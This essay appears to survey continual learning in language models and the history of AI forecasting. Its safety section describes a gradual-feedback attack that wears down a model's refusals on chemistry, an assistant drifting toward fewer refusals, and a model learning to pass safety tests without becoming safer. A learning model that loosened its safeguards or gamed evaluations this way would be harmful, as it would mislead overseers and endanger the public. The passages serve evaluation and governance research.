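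The benefit of scale is harder to find at the sizes companies use. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. They also found damage that ordinary tests miss. After legal training, one 80-billion-weight model scored 0.4% better on a standard knowledge test, but its reliability in other languages fell by 16.4%. It seems that larger models forget less when other things are equal, which is rare in practice.

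A model retains some of what it appears to forget. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Kotha and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it has been given, rather than erasing its abilities. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers taught models an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules, and continued training on the sentences that remained possible. The models' old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the underlying knowledge deteriorated only after much longer training. A developer may therefore be able to restore a lost ability cheaply, although a customer who gets a wrong answer cannot tell whether the ability is recoverable or has been erased.

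### Forgetting the words that new data leave out

An October 2026 study traced a large part of the damage to one place in the model. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied models that went on training in a new language or subject without any of their old data. Their explanation starts with how a language model chooses the next token. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. It also has a list of weights w_t for every token t in its vocabulary, known as that token's output embedding. The dot product of h and w_t gives the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability p_t. In training, the gradient for w_t is

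(p_t − 1) · h if t is the token that comes next, and p_t · h if it is not.

Training moves weights against the gradient, so the embedding of the correct token moves towards the hidden state h and all the others move away from it. If a developer trains an English-language model on Korean text, the English word "quarter" is never the correct token, so every step pushes its embedding away.

Each push is tiny, because the model gives "quarter" a probability close to zero in the middle of a Korean sentence. It can still move the weights, because developers usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If a tiny gradient always has the same sign, its average is as large as its typical size, and the weight takes a full-sized step. The weight barely moves when its gradient keeps changing sign, because the positive and negative values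 cancel in the average.

Adam adds a small constant ε to the divisor, which shrinks steps most when gradients are small. When a weight's gradients all point the same way and have typical size s, the weight moves s/(s + ε) of a full step. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, a rare token with s = 5 × 10⁻⁸ still moves 83% of a full step. Han and colleagues reduced this to 0.05% by raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, so the rest of the model continued to learn at its normal speed.

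They tested this one-line change on eight models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights, all learning Korean. In seven of them, it removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting, generally without reducing what the model learned. When they trained one of these seven six times, two of the runs showed little benefit and learned less Korean. The eighth and smallest model was unstable and collapsed at its best learning rate. The change also has to be in place during training; correcting the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

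The accountant's assistant would not gain much from this change. When the new material was ordinary English instructions, which use familiar words, the change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Most of the damage in that case was in the body of the model, where the new learning also happens, so slowing the changes to those weights can slow the learning too.

In the same study, the largest models seemed to forget very little, but they had trained on few new tokens for their size. When the 12-billion-weight model's training on Korean went from 40 million to 160 million tokens, the rise in its loss on old material grew from 0.044 to 0.076. Han and colleagues conclude that large models still forget, but later.

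A company that has its original training data and adds new text in a planned batch can now limit forgetting at modest expense. A customer who downloads a model without its data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave a 1-billion-weight Llama model only the marker that opens a document, let it write whatever came next, and used that text in place of the old data. This almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned a hardware design language. The remaining problem is scientific, because nobody has shown that such methods hold up in a large model over thousands of small, unplanned updates. Showing this would largely remove the obstacle.

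### Too few corrections

Even if updates did no damage, one customer gives the model very little to learn from. If the accountant corrects the assistant five times a day, 250 days a year, that makes 1,250 corrections a year. Luo and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples, which would take the accountant 80 years to produce. The corrections would also cover dozens of different matters, and perhaps three a year would be about financial years.

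A model that trains repeatedly on a small set of text tends to memorise it. Bethune and colleagues saw this in all their runs, the smallest of which used 300,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. The loss on the training text fell towards zero, while the loss on unseen text of the same kind fell at first and then rose, as the model learned the wording of its examples at the expense of what they had in common. A model trained on three remarks about April might memorise the three client names and still get the fourth client wrong.

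The corrections are also unreliable. The accountant may accept a wrong table in a hurry, or reject a correct one because the client has changed their mind. Silence could mean that the table was right or that nobody checked it. The accountant learns of some mistakes only when the tax authority writes, months after the conversation.

Pooling feedback from many customers, as Cursor does, gets around the shortage, but not for something that holds at only one firm.

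The same model can often act on one correction perfectly well while the correction is in its context window. The scientific problem is getting the model to learn as much from training on a single example as it does from reading it. Researchers have tried having the model write many variations and consequences of a new fact and training on those, or training it to answer without a note in its context as it would with the note there. If such methods worked reliably from a single remark, the shortage of examples would matter much less. Noisy and late feedback would still be a problem, though a company could reduce it by paying people to check results.

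### Finding the step that went wrong

A correction does not always identify the mistake. Suppose the assistant reads a ledger, sorts 300 invoices, converts two currencies and adds up the totals, and the accountant replies that the final figure is wrong. The mistake could be in any of those steps. Working out which action led to a bad or good result is called credit assignment.

Reinforcement learning handles this crudely but often successfully. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and told it only whether each attempt had succeeded. The training minimises

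− average of A(x, y) · log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. A(x, y) is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same request. The logarithm of a whole answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so A multiplies every token equally.

Suppose the model drafts the quarterly summary four times and gets it right once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Before any rescaling, A is 0.75 for the correct draft and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes every token in the three wrong drafts less likely, including the correct sums. Over many attempts this mostly evens out, because the correct sums also appear in the correct drafts and the wrong starting month does not. The models in the study learned, and they kept their old abilities better than models trained on answers written by others.

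The accountant, however, sees only one draft. The average of a single score is the score itself, so A is zero and the model learns nothing. A developer could compare the score with results on other requests, but those requests may have been easier or harder for unrelated reasons. A comment such as "the year starts in April" is much more informative than a score and nearly identifies the error, but many complaints are no more specific than "this is wrong".

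Getting reliable feedback on repeated attempts is also a scientific obstacle, and it is much smaller in some kinds of work than in others. Programmers write automatic tests, so a coding model can attempt a task hundreds of times and get feedback each time on whether the code runs. Accounting would need either a realistic copy of the client's books, in which the model could retry the job, or a judge that could reliably assess each step. Building the copy and running the attempts would also cost money.

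### Separate weights for every customer

Putting one firm's habits into a model's weights means storing and running separate weights for that firm. A full copy of a model the size of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so each customer would need at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips would sit idle whenever that customer was not using them. A shared model can also process many customers' requests in one batch, with the chips reading each weight from memory once and applying it to every request. Customers with different weights could not share these memory reads.

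Low-rank adapters avoid most of this, because all the customers can share one frozen model. In an ordinary layer, the model multiplies its input x by a large grid of weights W. With an adapter, it computes

output = W·x + B·(A·x)

Here A and B are narrow grids that differ for each customer, and they are unrelated to the letters in the earlier formulas. If W has 12,288 rows and columns, as some grids do in a model of GPT-3's width, and the adapter has a rank of 16, then A is 16 by 12,288 and B is 12,288 by 16. Together they have 393,216 weights, while W has 151 million. Adding adapters to two such grids in each of the 96 layers gives 75.5 million weights, or 151 megabytes, which is about 1/2,300 of a full copy. For 10,000 customers, the adapters take up 1.5 terabytes, while full copies would take up 3,500 terabytes. The chips can still process every customer's W·x together and add the customer-specific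 part afterwards.

Training an adapter is also manageable. Bethune and colleagues give the usual estimates, which are about six operations per weight for each token in training and two in reading, so learning from a conversation once takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it. The Adam optimizer also stores two running averages for each weight it trains. At four bytes each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes for the whole model but only 0.6 gigabytes for the adapter.

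The saving comes with drawbacks. Han and colleagues found that an adapter of rank 16, at its best learning rate, reduced forgetting by 12% but also reduced learning by 27%. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, an adapter learned less than full training and also forgot more. An adapter works only with the model it was trained with, so a company that releases a new model every few months has to retrain all its customers' adapters or abandon them.

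Serving is the most purely economic of the obstacles. Cheaper memory and better software for running thousands of adapters would remove most of it, and so would smaller models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that the model size needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

### Private data, hostile feedback and undoing an update

Memorisation can also expose confidential training text. If a shared model trained on the accountant's conversations and memorised some of them, another customer could conceivably get it to repeat a client's figures. Replay adds to the risk, and Chen and colleagues consider privacy an unresolved concern with the method. Separate adapters help because nobody else uses the accountant's weights, but the developer loses the benefit of pooled feedback.

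Feedback can also be hostile. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe an attacker who asks for help with chemistry in a series of harmless-looking lessons. Each lesson changes the model slightly, until it will answer questions it would once have refused. The attack ends with the conversation if the model is frozen, but it could affect every user if the model learns from its users and they share the weights. A filter that checks one message at a time might miss the attack, because no single message is harmful.

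The simplest way to undo a bad update is to restore a copy of the weights saved before it, but this also removes everything useful the model has learned since then, which could be months of learning if the developer notices the problem late. Removing only the bad part is much harder. Han and colleagues could not repair embeddings after they had drifted, even though they knew exactly which ones were affected.

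Policy can settle whose conversations a company may train on, how long it keeps them, and what happens when a customer asks for deletion. Giving each customer a separate adapter and logging every update would let a customer delete its own data without affecting anyone else. For a model that learns from everyone, removing one thing it has learned while keeping the rest is also a scientific problem.

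### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers and government institutes test models before release, for example to check whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The test results go out of date if the model changes afterwards. The abstract of the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many methods for aligning and evaluating models assume a single static model.

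The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives an example in which a model becomes less safe without anyone attacking it. A coding assistant refuses to help with what looks like hacking. The user protests that they are a security professional, which is usually true. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it learns that people who protest are generally honest, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The developer's earlier work on safety does not prevent this, because the updates change the same weights that store it.

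Some evidence suggests that safety training can wear away. Hou and colleagues cite the TRACE benchmark, in which training models on a sequence of new tasks weakened their safety behaviour and their ability to follow instructions. Training can also have unexpected side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. They also cite research in which fine-tuning a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave more broadly.

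Retesting a model after every update soon becomes unmanageable. Thede and colleagues built a test suite of about 19,300 items, a size they chose to keep it practical. If 10,000 customers each had an adapter that changed daily, the developer would have to run about 193 million test items a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such testing infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model that learns from everything it encounters could also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without getting any safer.

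Pacchiardi and colleagues would instead test how a model might change after release. Before release, testers would run copies of the model through many simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile, and measure how often the copies became dangerous. After release, software would try to forecast how each model would change. They want to start with products that have memory, since saved notes can already change how a system behaves over time. Freezing the weights therefore helps a safety test stay accurate for longer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

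Another proposal, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is to limit how far a model may drift from the version that passed testing, and to require new tests if it goes further. Drift could be measured as in *RL's Razor*, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to possible answers. In the study's language models, this measure explained about 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. However, it is an average over the new task, so a model could stay close to the original on almost every request and still change completely on the few that a weapons test covers.

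The obstacle is partly scientific, because testers cannot yet reliably predict how a learning model will change, and partly a matter of policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current rules in Europe, Britain and the United States are based on a clear distinction between developing a model and deploying it. Regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring, logs of what each model has learned, and approvals that expire. In January 2026 the Initiative considered none of these measures fully developed, but it also thought continual learning in the most advanced models was still some way off.

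## Up to 2024: early promises of machine intelligence and attempts to forecast jumps

Other forecasters have named a year. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the sources of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services, so he did not expect machines to take every job even once they could do the work. Machines could not do all human work by 1980 or 1985, so the forecast failed on either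 date.

The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he gave a later date, expecting a machine far cleverer than any human in about 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at MIT, may never have made the boldest forecast attributed to him. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this at the time and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser points out that the article has plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky himself had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which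 also proved too early.

Darrach wrote that no program could browse through a book or watch television and learn as it went along, the way a person does, a gap that researchers still discuss. That autumn Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had started a two-year project to close this gap, and they wanted a computer to understand nursery rhymes first.

Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this survey in *Michie and overoptimism* as its main evidence against the idea that researchers have said "twenty years" every year since the 1950s.

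Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. As quoted by Smith (2025), he said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

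Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images. But even perfect software for that would have left much of the job in place. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI tools have also made scans cheaper, which helped to raise caseloads by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The growth in jobs is therefore weak evidence of how well software reads scans, but it shows that a capability can arrive long before it affects employment.

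Companies and executives repeatedly predicted when driverless cars would arrive. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* lists three predictions: in 2012 Google's Sergey Brin promised them to everyone within five years, in 2014 Elon Musk made a similar prediction, and in 2015 Google predicted another five years. Ford and BMW then promised fully autonomous cars by 2021. Musk also promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York. According to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025), in 2016 he expected this in about two years, in 2017 he said it was on track for the end of that year, and in February 2018 he said it would take three months, or six at most. The roboticist Rodney Brooks kept a chart of the industry's target dates, and by the start of 2024 companies had missed every date on it that had passed.

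Driverless cars did arrive in some places. Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project, opened a service without drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates from state data that Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that month. Somebody who predicted in 2016 that one American suburb would have a driverless taxi by 2021 would have been right, but the driverless car for everyone that Brin predicted is nine years late.

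### Forecasts that were too cautious

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that forecasters usually underestimated technological progress. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon argued that people extend the past in a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially, and that they cannot foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

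Computers beat top players at the board game Go years earlier than some experts had forecast. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by roughly one rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

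Bostrom's extrapolation was sensible, and he made it conditional on the rate of improvement continuing. Progress sped up because AlphaGo combined the tree search of earlier programs with deep neural networks that evaluated positions and suggested moves. Both techniques were public in 2014, but the trend could not show how well they would work together.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake with mathematics. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% on the last day of that month, close to their forecast for 2025. Their forecasts were also too low for a test of general knowledge, but too high for how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures.

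### Whether AI is always twenty years away

These cases are famous partly because the forecasters were so wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

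Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 other predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions might share the faults of the old ones. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

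The comparison with non-experts turned out to be based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction, with "expert authority" as one category. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

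Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. Overall, 36% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working on human-level AI and 27% among other AI researchers. A forecaster's field therefore seems to matter, although the groups are small. The new range is wider than the original 16 to 25 years, so it should contain more predictions anyway. The recount therefore only weakly supports a special preference for twenty years.

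AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection with 65 entries, which excludes duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries collected in a biased way. The median date stayed at 2030. People who volunteered a forecast in public tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people answering surveys.

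Comparing failed predictions with all predictions is also flawed, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose people made three predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, that AI would arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that it still had not arrived by 2005. Three of the nine predictions have failed, two of them 10-year predictions and one a 20-year prediction. The failures are mostly short because the long predictions have not had time to fail, even though people's prediction habits never changed. If failed predictions look like the whole collection, habits probably changed at some point. Directly comparing predictions from before and after 2000 is less reassuring, since both groups put AI a similar number of years away.

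A forecaster can keep pushing back the predicted date of human-level AI without being irrational. Suppose a forecaster believes that the hazard rate of human-level AI, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already, is always 3.4%. The chance that it does not arrive within 20 years is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. The forecaster can therefore say "even odds within twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 without contradiction. The belief may still be wrong, and a forecaster who never changes the 3.4% is ignoring whatever researchers learned in between.

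### How often technology jumps

Another approach is to ask how often any technology has jumped ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the progress came 95 years early.

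The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the temperature at which materials superconduct. In 20 of them they found at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was also clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Katja Grace listed them in a companion article in 2020:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
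|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The ship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
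| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. The date of a jump can also be ambiguous. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 stopped working within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866.

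Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one clear jump of more than a century, but this share is probably too high to use as a base rate for AI because the researchers started from inventions that looked like jumps. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 technological trends contain such a jump, so the true share is 2%. If investigators look for famous leaps, find 12 of those 20 and also study 26 trends without one, they will still get 32%. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Some of the trends covered only short periods and may have had jumps outside them, but that is unlikely to offset the bias from how the trends were chosen.

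The ten-year threshold is also a poor fit for a field that moves quickly. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, did not pass it, though most researchers would call AlexNet a breakthrough. The best system in the annual ImageNet competition mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points. AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4%. At the earlier pace, that would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. Under METR's older estimate that the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 145,000 hours, or more than 70 working years.

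AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether human-level AI might be an exception to the low base rate of discontinuous progress. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a large jump. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things, yet large jumps have stayed rare. Another argument is that AI has uneven skills. By the time a driverless car is safe enough in every situation to replace a driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. By the same reasoning, a model that lacked only the ability to learn on the job might become a superhuman worker once it gained that ability. AI Impacts answers that companies can usually use a new technology alongside people before it can replace them, which makes the gains more gradual. It found none of the arguments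 for a jump convincing but left the question open.

I find that answer persuasive for driverless cars only in part, since a taxi without a driver either needs a driver or does not.

### What scaling laws can predict

From 2020, forecasters had a much better tool than the history of ships and bridges. Researchers at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

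loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 remains at any scale because text is never fully predictable. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.94. With ten times as many of each, which takes about 100 times as much computation, it gives 1.81.

Such curves can be accurate even when extrapolated far beyond the data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. But a developer cannot tell from a predicted fall in loss, say from 1.94 to 1.81, whether the new model will be able to reconcile a ledger.

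The reason is that the loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and any one skill affects few of them. Suppose a certain kind of bookkeeping matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average falls by 0.00045, far too little to notice on the curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a smooth curve may even consist of many small, sudden gains. In this model, a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If that frequency falls off in the right way from one skill to the next, the total loss declines smoothly even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

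OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's abilities. It estimated how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of its computation. This works when small models already solve the problems occasionally, because their success rate can be extrapolated. Larger models had been doing worse on another test, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

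### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that it calls emergent. It defines these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply.

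GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested trying a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design and about three times as many weights. Even GPT-3's builders could not tell whether the problem needed a new method or a larger model.

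Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes largely from how researchers score answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

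Suppose the accountant's quarterly summary comes down to ten tokens that all have to be right, and that errors in them are independent. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole summary right with probability p¹⁰:

| Loss per token | Each token right | Tokens right out of ten, on average | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
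| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The model improves from 8.0 to 9.9 out of ten when scored by tokens, but from nearly useless to quite good when scored by finished summaries. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly with size when they measured how many tokens of an answer were wrong, instead of whether all were right. When they used more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero occasionally succeeded. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

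Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress. The reply goes further and is convincing about many of the graphs, but it is less helpful for predicting when a model will be able to do a task. An accountant cannot send a client a summary with one wrong figure in ten, so exact matching is the score to use for that prediction.

To predict when the assistant will become useful, a forecaster needs to know how fast the error per token is falling, how long the task is and what success rate users require. Suppose the error per token is now 20% and halves every year. For a 90% chance of getting all ten tokens of a task right, the error must fall to about 1%, which would take a little over four years. For a task of 100 tokens, the wait is seven and a half years. If the error falls by 40% a year instead of 50%, the waits become almost six years and just over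 ten. All four forecasts assume that the error falls perfectly smoothly.

Another assumption is that errors are independent, but a model that misunderstands the financial year gets many figures wrong at once. If all ten tokens were always right or wrong together, a model with 80% accuracy per token would also complete 80% of the summaries, and the sharp rise would disappear.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues described another complication with multiple-choice tests in a 2024 paper on why abilities remain hard to predict. A model may raise the probability of the right option from 10% to 20% but raise that of a wrong option from 8% to 25%, so that it now gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, which the scaling law for average loss does not predict.

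### o1 and jumps that need a new method

All these curves describe what happens when developers scale up an existing method. Armstrong and Sotala call such progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", which depends on an idea nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Even video games, which require a lot of creative work, rarely miss their release dates by huge margins. As an example of a problem that needs insight, Armstrong and Sotala give the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

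On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. The training changed the model's weights, but like those of earlier models, they did not change during use.

Most of the techniques had been public for years. In 2021 OpenAI researchers had a model write many solutions to a school mathematics problem and trained a second model to pick the best. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that giving PaLM examples with the intermediate steps written out raised its score on the same kind of problem from 18% to 57%, without changing its weights. Two months later Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR*, which trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning reaches the right answer. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023)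 scored each step of a solution instead of only the result. In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a small model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

That last gain was useful, but it was a poor guide to the size of the next one. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems. The full version of o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. On questions in biology, physics and chemistry written for people with doctorates, o1 scored about 77%, while experts scored about 70%. In programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

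The o1 preview that customers could use in September was weaker, scoring about 45% on the AIME, and the full model followed in December. o1 was clearly a capability jump in competition mathematics, but someone who followed only software tasks might have missed it. On METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete, the preview was only slightly ahead of a model that Anthropic had released in June. OpenAI's human judges also did not prefer the preview to GPT-4o for personal writing.

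Journalists did predict when the model would be released, using information from people who knew what OpenAI had already built. Reuters reported on the project, code-named Strawberry, in July 2024, and The Information reported in August that OpenAI hoped to launch it that autumn. Before these leaks, nobody seems to have published a date for a model of this kind, although the papers were public.

Reading the earlier papers would not have shown which ingredients mattered. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps or used a second model to score each step. When DeepSeek published its own reasoning model in January 2025, it reported little success with either method. One version improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME with training that rewarded only correct final answers and adherence to a simple format. The idea had been available since at least 2022, but it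 needed a capable enough starting model and someone willing to run the training for long enough.

A wide range of dates may be the best possible forecast for a new method. On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. Large language models arguably fit, since they became famous around the start of that period and their underlying design dates from 2017. But they are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge could call the prediction wrong.

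The timing of the next step was easier to predict. OpenAI published graphs with o1 showing that its AIME score rose steadily each time the company multiplied the computation used for training or for answering, and anyone could extend those lines. In December 2024, three months after the o1 preview, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 96.7% on the AIME.

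## 2025 to mid-2026: continual learning is named as the missing ability and given dates

With o1 and o3, OpenAI had largely answered a standard complaint that language models could not work through a hard problem. During 2025 it became more common to complain that they could not learn continually. According to the abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote talk from that year, researchers often point to continual learning as a major missing component of AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what still separated language models from systems that could automate most intellectual work, and chose learning after deployment as one of its eight indicators of progress.

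Much of the argument over dates goes back to a June 2025 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), whose host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviews AI researchers.

### Patel's argument

Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his show. The tools used language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick clips to post, and draft essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model perfectly.

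Patel was most bothered that the score stayed there. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and changing how they worked, but he could only rewrite a model's instructions. Models did improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs would be bad, but after he showed it a paragraph he had written himself, its next suggestion might be good. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his style.

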